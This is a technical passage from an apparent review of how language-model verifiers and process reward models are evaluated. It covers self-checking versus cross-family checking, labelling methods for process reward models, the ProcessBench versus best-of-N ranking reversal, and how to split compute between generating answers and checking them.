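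The test covered only 12 models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, so it left out the largest models in the study. The correlation also shows only that verifier gain ranks pairs sensibly, and the size of the gain could still be wrong. Verifier gain pools the answers to all problems, which can make it far too high. Suppose a generator solves one problem 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 on both. Half of the answers are correct, pooled precision is 0.9, and verifier gain is 0.40. But if the generator keeps answering each problem until the verifier accepts, its final answer is right 99.9% of the time on the first problem and only 8% on the second. The average is 54%, a real gain of 0.04. Most of the pooled gain came from the verifier accepting more answers to the easy problem than to the hard one, which doesn't help a user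 who needs both solved.

Even so, verifier gain is a better guide than the verifier's accuracy (the share of its verdicts that are right). The table shows two made-up verifiers judging a generator that is right 80% of the time.

| | TPR | FPR | Verifier accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Verifier B | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.07 |

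Verifier B is more accurate because most answers are correct and it accepts nearly all the correct ones. But it also accepts twice as many wrong answers as the other verifier, so its gain is smaller.

### Checking within the family

In the study by Lu and colleagues, larger models were more accurate verifiers and rejected fewer correct answers. Their false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers they accepted, changed less consistently with size but often rose. The pattern was clearer when the researchers compared verifiers by how well they solved problems themselves. Better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers and more of those from other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

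Self-checking produced the smallest gains, and better solvers gained no more from it than weaker ones. Gains from checking within a model family rose slightly with solving ability, and checking across families had the greatest potential. For the reasoning models (Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models), gains were largest across families, smaller within a family and minimal for self-checking. The values appear only in charts, so the ordering is more reliable than any number estimated from them.

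Part of this pattern comes from the study's design. When a model checks itself, a stronger verifier is also a stronger generator, which has less to gain from any check. Checks within a strong family such as Qwen3 have the same problem. The comparison across families tests each verifier on a broader mix of generators, so it comes closer to isolating the verifier's ability.

Jin and colleagues separated these effects in an experiment on medical images and still found that all six models favoured their own errors. So the bias is real, but the trends Lu and colleagues found probably overstate how quickly it grows as models get stronger.

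To see why models are poor checkers of others in their family, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the two models' solutions were in 24 pairs within a family and 108 across families. They used a language model to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, and averaged the similarity over all problems. In both groups, the verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more alike. Gains across families fell as similarity rose, but gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

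A second measure, the probability the verifier assigns to the generator's text, gave similar results. Neither measure fully isolates a shared way of reasoning. Two strong models may write similar solutions simply because both are usually right, so similarity may partly reflect the generator's strength.

Family names are only a rough guide to similarity. The study counts a base model and its post-trained version as separate families, and its four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. Some pairs labelled cross-family therefore descend from the same model, which may make the benefit of choosing an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

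Post-training made Qwen2.5 and especially Qwen3 better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers. But in both families it raised the FPR for self-checking and lowered the gain, even though the models rejected fewer of their own correct answers. A developer who upgrades from a base model to its post-trained version may therefore benefit less from having the model check its own answers.

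### Whether self-checking improves with scale

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that the relative benefit of self-checking grows with the amount of computation used to pretrain a model. They tested base models from seven families, sampled 128 answers to each problem, had the verifier judge each answer once, and kept the answers that scored well enough. Their generation-verification gap is

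gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*),

where *f* is the generator, *g* is the verifier and *J* is accuracy averaged over problems. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, this is the verifier gain on each problem, averaged over problems. In the example of one easy and one hard problem, it gives the realistic 0.04 and not the pooled 0.40. The relative gap divides the improvement on each problem by the room for improvement:

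relative gap = average over problems of (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

Changing one model at a time gave results that fit the other studies. The gap grew with the verifier's pretraining computation and shrank as the generator became more capable. A small model checking a large one didn't always produce a positive gap.

For self-checking, however, Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew steadily but the absolute gap did not. Lu and colleagues measured something closer to the absolute gap, which explains much of the apparent contradiction.

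The relative gap can also rise when a model gets no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the two rates are the same on every problem and the generator's accuracy is *a*, the relative gap is

*a* × (TPR − FPR) / (*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR),

which increases with *a*. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5, raising the generator's accuracy from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the relative gap from 0.14 to 0.39, while the absolute gap falls from 0.11 to 0.08.

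The published results include a similar case on grade-school maths, where the models scored their own answers from 1 to 10. Accuracy rose from 48.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to 81.7% for the 72-billion one. The absolute gap fell from 2.8 to 2.1 points, and the relative gap rose from 10.0% to 14.3%. If the ratio of TPR to FPR had stayed the same, higher accuracy alone would have raised the relative gap to about 15.6%. So the larger model separated its own right and wrong answers about as well as the smaller one did, though its mistakes were probably subtler.

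In the older Qwen1.5 family, the larger model does seem to be a better judge of its own work. The same calculation predicts a rise from 6.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model to about 9.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model, but the reported figure for the larger model is 15.0%. Both calculations are rough because they assume the verifier's rates don't vary between problems.

Lu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference, that reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a separate check to find. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also gained more from self-checking, as the explanation predicts.

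Other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Qwen2.5 rarely writes such phrases, yet post-training still lowered its gain from self-checking. When Song and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on post-trained models, the relative gap also stopped growing with scale for Qwen2.5-Instruct, as it did for Qwen1.5-Chat.

The keyword count is also a weak measure of checking. An output counts if it contains a single "wait", even if the model then checks nothing, and longer outputs are more likely to include one. A better test would run the same reasoning model with its thinking mode on and off, and compare how much a separate check adds in each case.

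*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that, on science questions, the AUROC of Qwen models judging their own answers rose from about 0.77 at 1.5 billion parameters to about 0.89 at 7 billion. But a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters was not a strong judge of its own answers. This fits the idea that reasoning models gain less from a separate check, though the Qwen and DeepSeek models also differ in other ways.

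On some tasks, models gain little from checking their own answers. Song and colleagues found gains below one point on trivia questions, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Most models also gained nothing on four-by-four sudoku, even though a completed grid is much easier to check than to produce. The exception was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, whose score rose from 8.8% to 25.8%.

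Across their wider range of verifiers, Lu and colleagues found higher gains on maths, logic and Sudoku than on knowledge questions. Matrix multiplication was less promising, and they suggest that there is no clear shortcut for checking it. Freivalds' algorithm does provide one, by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results. But it saves little for four-by-four matrices, where it takes 48 multiplications instead of 64.

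### Selecting an answer or solving the problem

Models can be worse at checking answers than at solving the problems. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports this for several model families on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones, and they often missed a small error in a nearly correct solution. Giving them explicit criteria improved their verdicts. *The Verification Horizon* argues that checking has also become the harder task for coding agents, because any test or judge is only a stand-in for what the user wanted.

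A model that checks solutions less accurately than it solves problems would do better to solve the problem itself and accept only answers that match its own. Its verdicts would then be right at least as often as its solutions, so for such a model, reading the candidate's solution makes its verdicts less accurate.

Whenever a strong verifier improves a weaker generator's answers, the verifier may be good at selecting, or it may just be solving the problem itself. If it would do as well on its own, the developer could drop the generator. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) describes a control that separates the two explanations. The researchers had Qwen3.5-27B answer multiple-choice questions about long videos eight times each. A second model was given frames from the video and chose among the candidate answers, then answered the same questions without being given the candidates. The researchers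 call the difference in accuracy the Selection Increment.

The table gives results for three of the verifiers on Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 questions with six options each. Majority voting scored about 59%, and at least one of the eight answers was right for 78.8% of the questions.

| Verifier | Answering alone | Choosing among candidates | Selection Increment | Compared with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
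| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

Phi-3.5-Vision, the weakest verifier, benefited most from seeing the candidates, but a developer would have done better to take the majority answer. A weak solver can easily achieve a large Selection Increment because the list of candidates shows which answer is most common. A model that always copied that answer would score about 59%, however poor its own answers were. Phi-3.5-Vision scored lower than that, and on another benchmark it tended to pick options near the top of the list.

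Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, beat majority voting mostly because it was good at answering the questions. On another benchmark, TempCompass, it scored 7.9 points above majority voting when it chose among eight candidates, but about one point higher still when it answered directly. The candidates therefore wasted computation, even though such a lead over majority voting would normally count as a success for verification.

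The control is fair only if the verifier has the same chance to solve the problem in both conditions. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 55.6% accuracy when it wrote its eight reasoned answers from 64 frames, but only 27.7% when it answered alone as a verifier. The solo test almost certainly understates its ability, so its Selection Increment of 28.7 points means little.

A verifier can also give an answer that isn't among the candidates, and ordinary scoring counts this as a successful selection. When the researchers counted only answers from the list and corrected for the number of comparisons, the largest margin over majority voting on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant. The 7.9-point margin on TempCompass is stronger evidence that the pipeline beats majority voting, but not that selection is the reason.

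### Strong generators, weak generators and self-checks

When the generator is weak and a stronger model is available, the developer should first measure how well the stronger model solves the problems alone. If it gets more right that way than by selecting among the weak generator's answers, it should replace the generator. Using it as a checker is worth considering if checking an answer takes much less compute than solving the problem, but this advantage shrinks when each problem has several candidate answers to check. If the stronger model is too expensive to run on every problem, the developer can instead train a small verifier on the generator's own labelled answers, as Cobbe and colleagues showed. Training the verifier requires many problems with known answers, and the developer may have to retrain it when the generator changes.

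A developer with a strong generator should first measure how often majority voting is right. In *Selecting or Solving?*, no verifier beat majority voting where voting scored above roughly 87%, and on one benchmark where it scored 91%, both frontier verifiers made the results worse. That threshold rests on only two sets of candidates, so it may not hold elsewhere. Below it, a verifier that is stronger than the generator and from another model family is most likely to help. If no stronger model is available, the developer can compare similarly strong models from other families by how many of the generator's mistakes each accepts. A much weaker model is a poor choice unless it has been trained for the task.

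Having a model check its own answers is worth the extra computation only if it beats majority voting, and it often doesn't. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B scored 12 of its own answers to each problem and submitted the one it scored highest. This did worse than majority voting on five of seven benchmarks, including olympiad maths (62.2% against 65.4%) and graduate-level science (26.3% against 33.3%), and the results were equal or nearly equal on the other two.

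Repeating the check doesn't necessarily help. Jin and colleagues let models revise their answers to questions about medical images over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end, and the model judged them correct. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers.

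A narrower check worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model answer again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers disagreed, the researchers reduced the disagreement to one visible detail. A fresh copy of the model described that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule determined from the description whether to keep the first answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The check can't catch a mistake that the model repeats when it answers again.

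*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to check their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and that the skill carried over to solutions written by another model. A developer who can use only one model can therefore gain more by training it to check solutions than by asking it whether its answer is right.

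## Training and testing process reward models

Training a process reward model (PRM) usually requires a label for every step of a solution. Developers get these labels from people or a judge model, or by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. The source of the labels affects what the PRM learns to measure and which tests it does well on, and two common tests can rank the same PRMs in opposite orders.

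### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled training set. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems, and all the solutions came from a single generator based on GPT-4. Labellers could see the final answer to each problem but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. They stopped labelling each solution at the first wrong step.

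A verifier learns little from obvious mistakes, so "Let's Verify Step by Step" mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that its current process reward model (PRM) had scored highly. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM stood in for the labellers, choosing solutions this way made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The PRM trained on the human labels, choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, picked one with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

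People also made the labels for the main test of PRMs, *ProcessBench*. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions from 12 open models and had experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics mark the first wrong step in each. The experts left later steps unmarked because it is unclear whether to call a step correct when it follows validly from a false number. At least three experts had to agree on each solution. The team discarded about 30% for lack of agreement, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the hardest cases to judge.

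On this test, a verifier must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The test's F1 score is a stricter version of balanced F1, because a verifier gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it identifies the wrong step as the first error.

The experts also found wrong steps in some solutions that had a correct final answer. The share of these solutions with a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and 18.8% on MATH. On two olympiad-level sets, it was 32.2% (OlympiadBench) and 51.8% (Omni-MATH).

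### Labels from completed solutions

Human labels are expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo estimation to label steps. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model write several endings (often eight), and compare each final answer with the answer key. The step's soft label is the share of endings that reach the right answer. Its hard label is usually "correct" if at least one ending does and "wrong" otherwise.

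Tim's cable bill shows how this method can mislabel a step. The flawed solution priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16. If a weak model continues from that step, it might subtract $10 and $8 from $60 and get $42 in all eight endings, so the step is correctly labeled "wrong". A stronger model might correct the mistake and reach the right answer of $34 in three of its eight endings. The same step would then get a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of "correct".

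A weak completing model causes the opposite error on hard problems. It may fail to solve the problem even from a correct step, which then gets the label "wrong". The table uses made-up numbers for one hard problem, with eight endings per step.

| Completing model | Step | Chance that one ending is right | Chance of the label "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Correct | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Weak | Wrong | 0.01 | 0.08 |
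| Strong | Correct | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Strong | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.94 |

Requiring at least five right endings would fix most of the strong model's errors, reducing the last figure from 0.94 to 0.06. But the weak model would then label almost every correct step as wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried a range of thresholds on real data and found that stricter ones produced worse PRMs. They recommend counting a step as correct if any ending succeeds.

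These labels measure the chance that a particular model will reach the right answer from a given point. In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts this is called a value model. Its predictions can help decide which partial solution to continue, but they don't show whether the latest step is correct. The model that completes the partial solutions is often the generator itself or a closely related model, so the generator's strength directly affects the verifier's training data. If a developer upgrades the generator and uses it to relabel the same solutions, some of the labels will change even though the steps are the same.

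Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared Monte Carlo labels from four models with the experts' labels in ProcessBench and measured how often each model solved each problem. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from problems the model rarely solved. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems the model usually solved, as one would expect if it was recovering from wrong steps. These late labels were spread more evenly for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

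### Two tests, opposite rankings

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared Monte Carlo, judge and human labels by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model. For the judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked each solution step by step and stopped at the first error. The Monte Carlo and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels came from PRM800K.

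In the table, best-of-8 is the average accuracy on seven benchmarks when the PRM chose one of eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The other columns are F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Labels | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Judge model | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
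| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The Monte Carlo model was the best of the three at choosing answers and the worst at finding the first wrong step. None of them beat majority voting, which averaged 66.2 on the same answers.

The best-of-8 ranking is weak evidence. The Monte Carlo model led the human-labelled one by a single point, and about two thirds of that lead came from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where it scored 41.9 against 37.1. The gap on ProcessBench is much larger, at 16.4 points, but some of it may be due to the solutions rather than the labels, because PRM800K contains different problems and solutions from a different generator. The judge and Monte Carlo labels cover the same solutions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the labels better. In that comparison, the judge labels were 6.4 points ahead.

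Difficulty explains most of the reversal on ProcessBench. On grade-school problems, the Monte Carlo model beat the human-labelled one by 5.8 points. The models that complete the solutions can usually finish these problems from a correct step, and few right answers come from flawed reasoning, so the Monte Carlo labels contain fewer errors. On the two olympiad-level sets, the Monte Carlo model's F1 fell to about 20, while the human-labelled model scored 50.7 and 44.3, even though the problems in its training set, PRM800K, all come from the easier MATH set.

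The Monte Carlo model accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the human-labelled model, as one would expect if it had learned from hard but correct steps labelled "wrong". Monte Carlo labels can fail in other ways too. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on Math-Shepherd, an older Monte Carlo dataset, the PRM accepted 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but located the error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones. A developer therefore can't correct for Monte Carlo labels just by making the PRM more lenient.

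### Why best-of-N flatters a tolerant PRM

Best-of-N gives credit only for the final answer. Suppose a generator writes eight solutions to an olympiad problem. Three reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and the other five reach wrong answers. A PRM that tolerates flawed reasoning when the answer looks right will choose one of the three and get full credit. A strict PRM will give all eight a low score, so its choice may be little better than a random pick, which would be right 3/8 of the time. If one of the eight solutions were sound, both PRMs could get the credit. Rejecting a flawed solution with a right answer can therefore lower a PRM's best-of-N score but never raise it.

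ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer but have at least one wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd located the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K did so in 38.2%. Yet their best-of-8 scores were nearly the same, at 64.3 and 64.9 respectively.

ProcessBench's strict scoring also contributes to the reversal. Ding and colleagues found that, on problems the completing model usually solved, Monte Carlo labels tended to place the error slightly too late. A PRM that learns to do the same fails on ProcessBench but still gives the flawed solution a low score, which is enough for selection. Part of the 16.4-point gap may therefore come from marking the wrong step rather than missing the error.

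A reward model can do well on best-of-N without being good at finding wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues compared a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model with their best PRM of the same size. The outcome model scored 68.9 on best-of-8, almost the same as the PRM's 69.3, but only 38.9 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds wrong steps, where the PRM scored 78.3. With 64 answers per problem, on a different mix of six benchmarks, the outcome model was slightly ahead, at 60.5 against 59.2.

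Some PRMs behave like outcome models. Zhang and colleagues found that four open PRMs each gave their lowest step score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. These models may still be useful to a developer who only needs right answers. But if people will read the reasoning or build on it, the PRM needs a step-level test as well.

### Repairing Monte Carlo labels

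Completing models and judge models tend to make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues combined them through consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on this smaller set did about as well as one trained on all the judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. Best-of-8 scores hardly changed, so a team using only that test would have seen little benefit from filtering.

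After filtering, hard labels also worked much better than soft ones. A soft label gives a correct step on a difficult problem a value well below 1, which makes correct steps harder to distinguish from wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained their released PRMs on consensus-filtered data. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the 61.2 of the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped label its data. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3. On best-of-8, the smaller PRM averaged 67.6 and the larger 69.3, both above majority voting. But with a 72-billion-parameter generator, the smaller PRM scored 69.9, just below majority voting at 70.2, and the larger one was only half a point ahead of majority voting. The larger PRM is the one that did so much worse on *Hard2Verify*, whose solutions come from much stronger generators.

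Ding and colleagues tried to correct the labels without a judge. They divided each soft label by the completing model's solve rate on that problem and capped the result at 1. If 20% of endings succeed after a step, the step gets 0.8 on a problem the model solves 25% of the time, but only 0.25 on one it solves 80% of the time. They also kept only problems that the model solved often enough. They used the adjusted labels only for the two steps before the apparent error, where the true error was most likely to be.

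The best PRM trained on the corrected labels averaged 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels from the same base model. The gain came mostly from easy problems. The PRM trained on corrected labels scored 80.9 on GSM8K, against 68.2 with human labels, but only 45.9 on OlympiadBench, against 50.7. It also accepted only 47.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. Dividing by the solve rate can't help when every ending fails, because the score stays at zero.

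### Combining step scores

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. The usual options are the product of all the scores, the lowest score and the score of the last step.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues compared the product with the minimum score and found that the product worked slightly better. However, the product penalises longer solutions. Five steps scored at 0.95 give 0.77, while twenty give 0.36. The minimum avoids this, but it ignores every step except the lowest-scoring one.

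Taking the product or the minimum of the step scores doesn't make much sense for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. Suppose a sound solution to a hard problem gets scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, because each step makes the answer easier to reach. The product is only 0.30 and the minimum is only 0.6, but the last score, 1.0, already takes the earlier steps into account. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using the last score for these PRMs, and the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Using only the last score turns the PRM into an outcome reward model, because nothing is left to complete after the last step and its Monte Carlo label is just whether the answer is right.

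Their best-of-8 results only partly support this rule.

| PRM | Labels | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Consensus | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |

Using the last step was the best of the three rules for one of the two Monte Carlo PRMs and the worst for the other. For a single PRM, the choice of rule changed the result by up to 1.8 points, more than the one-point gap between Monte Carlo and human labels in the main comparison. A fair comparison of PRMs should therefore try all three rules for each model, and a developer should choose the rule using a separate set of problems.

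### New labelling methods in 2026

Two 2026 studies make fuller use of final-answer labels, which take almost no effort to collect where an answer key exists. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM without step labels. For each step, their model estimates the probability that the solution contains an error up to that point. Training combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution and compares that prediction with the final-answer label.

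The way of combining them matters. When the researchers used only the highest estimate, the PRM learned to put all the useful information at the last step and became an outcome reward model. They therefore used a weighted average,

prediction = Σ *w*ₜ*p*ₜ, with *w*ₜ proportional to exp(*p*ₜ/α),

where *p*ₜ is the estimated probability of an error by step *t*. Steps with a higher estimate count for more, but every step has some influence. A small α brings the result close to the maximum, and a large α brings it close to a plain average.

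When trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions, this PRM averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 using Monte Carlo labels. It also didn't require generating all the extra endings. Jia and colleagues chose α using the MATH part of the benchmark, which may have raised the score there slightly, but the method also beat Monte Carlo labels on the other three parts. It scored only 26.2 and 19.9 on the olympiad-level sets, and training on human labels still gives much better results.

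In another experiment, researchers gave PRM800K solutions one label each, based on whether people had found a wrong step. Training on these labels worked nearly as well as training on all the individual step labels. This suggests that the main weakness of final-answer labels may be that they count flawed reasoning as correct, rather than that they don't show where the error is.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combined the two kinds of supervision. They also dropped the assumption that a solution stays wrong after its first error, since reasoning models often catch their own mistakes. For each step, their PRM estimates a probability that the step breaks a valid solution and a probability that it repairs an invalid one. The chance that the solution is valid after the step is

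valid before × (1 − break) + invalid before × repair.

Suppose the step that prices the bundle at $8 has a break probability of 0.9, so the chance that Tim's solution is valid drops from 1 to 0.1. If the next step corrects the price to $16, with a break probability of 0 and a repair probability of 0.8, the chance rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. A product of ordinary step scores could never rise after a drop.

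The model was trained on a fifth of PRM800K plus a larger set of solutions with outcome labels, and then with one kind of label removed at a time. Best-of-N scores are averaged over six generators and over values of N from 8 to 128 answers per problem.

| Training labels | Best-of-N | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0 | 58.3 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 65.8 |

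The reversal that Zhang and colleagues found also appears here, with newer models and without Monte Carlo labels. When only one type of label was used, outcome labels were better for selection, while step labels were better for finding errors. Using both types added almost nothing to best-of-N but 7.5 points on ProcessBench compared with step labels alone.

The evidence for modelling repairs is weaker. Leaving them out lowered the best-of-N score by 0.8 points and the ProcessBench score by 1.3, though ProcessBench is a poor test of this feature because it only covers finding the first error. Training on first-error labels alone can still be risky when the generator is a reasoning model. On answers from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, a standard PRM trained only on the PRM800K labels picked the right answer 46.0% of the time, which was worse than taking a single sample (51.6%).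 The new PRM reached 63.3%, but one trained only on outcomes reached 62.4%, so the outcome labels probably account for most of the improvement.

Formal proof checkers can also supply labels, but they raise the problem of what counts as a wrong step. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean and marks the first one that Lean can't confirm. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, so a PRM trained on the Lean labels may flag a true but unjustified step before the first error marked by experts. *LeanPRM* suggests that this explains most of its shortfall on ProcessBench, but doesn't test this directly. The number of flags placed before the experts' first error rose from 158 to 236 to 379 across three points in training. That is consistent with the explanation, but the training data changed after the first point. Translation can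 also introduce errors. In one example from the paper, a step used a true fact about dividing *x*ᵐ − *y*ᵐ by *x* − *y*, but the Lean version misnamed the library theorem, so the sound step was labeled "wrong".

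## Spending more compute on verification

A discriminative verifier, including most PRMs, scores a solution in one pass, and running it again gives the same score. A generative verifier writes a different check each time, so a developer can often make it more accurate by running more checks. The same compute could instead be used to generate more answers for majority voting.

### How a generative verifier learns and scores

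Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper included the example of Tim's cable bill, trained their verifier like any language model, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In the simplest version, each training text consists of a problem, a solution, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the right reply. The score for a new solution is the probability the verifier assigns to "Yes" as the next token after the same question.

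A more accurate version writes out its reasoning before the verdict, so it needs written checks to learn from. For the maths verifier, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them. It was given each solution alongside a reference solution that reached the right answer, then checked the solution step by step and gave a verdict. The researchers kept only the checks with the right verdict. Without the reference, many poor checks would have passed this filter, because even a random verdict is right half the time. The trained verifier works without a reference. Its training data also included correct solutions, because learning to solve problems can help a model check solutions.

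Any single check can contain mistakes, so the final score is an average over *K* checks:

score = (1/*K*) × Σ *P*("Yes" | problem, solution, check *k*).

Averaging three checks that end with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 gives a score of 0.4. This reduces random errors but can't remove an error that most checks share. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found that a majority vote can even entrench such an error.

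A 9-billion-parameter verifier that checked each solution 32 times raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on grade-school problems from 73% to 93.4%. Although the verifier was trained only on grade-school problems, it also raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6% by choosing among 32 answers. These models are now far behind the best, but later verifiers still score solutions the same way. The 2024 comparison with majority voting gave both methods the same number of answers and did not count the compute used for the checks.

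### Splitting a fixed budget between answers and checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted that cost. Two of them had also worked on the 2024 paper. If the generator writes *S* answers and the verifier checks each one *V* times, the total cost is

*C* = *S* × (1 + λ*V*),

where λ is the cost of one check divided by the cost of one answer. Majority voting has no checks, so its cost is just *S*. For their fine-tuned verifiers, λ was 2, because they allowed a check to be twice as long as an answer. Eight answers with 32 checks each therefore cost as much as 520 answers without checks.

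In each experiment, the same model (or a fine-tuned copy of it) wrote the answers and checked them. The table shows compute as a multiple of what majority voting needed to reach its best result. AIME is a US high-school competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Problems | Verifier | Compute to match majority voting | Gain over majority voting | Compute for that gain |
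|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | Almost 100% | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | Prompted | Not stated | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Majority voting was better at low budgets in every case. But for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, it stopped improving at around 128 answers, and beyond that only verification could raise accuracy. Some of the gains are too small to trust. On AIME 2025, a 2.5% gain is less than one problem, and the MATH results come from a sample of 128 problems and the GPQA results from 64.

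Singhi and colleagues estimated how developers who do use checks should split compute between generating answers and checking them. They tried up to 128 answers and 128 checks per answer with the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, found the most accurate combination at each budget and fitted a curve. The best number of answers grew as *C*^0.57 and the best number of checks per answer as *C*^0.39, where *C* is the compute budget. With 16 times the budget, a developer should therefore sample about 4.9 times as many answers and check each one about 2.9 times as often.

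The second exponent is for checks per answer, so the total number of checks grows as *C*^0.96, faster than the number of answers. With λ at 2 and eight checks per answer, 94% of the compute goes to checking, so the exponents don't imply spending mostly on answers.

Checks improve accuracy more for the compute they use when the verifier is better. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier matched the accuracy of the same model with only a prompt while using up to 16 times less compute. Fine-tuning also takes compute, and here it relied on a stronger model, GPT-4o, to write the training checks. A developer who runs the verifier often can quickly save enough compute to make up for this.

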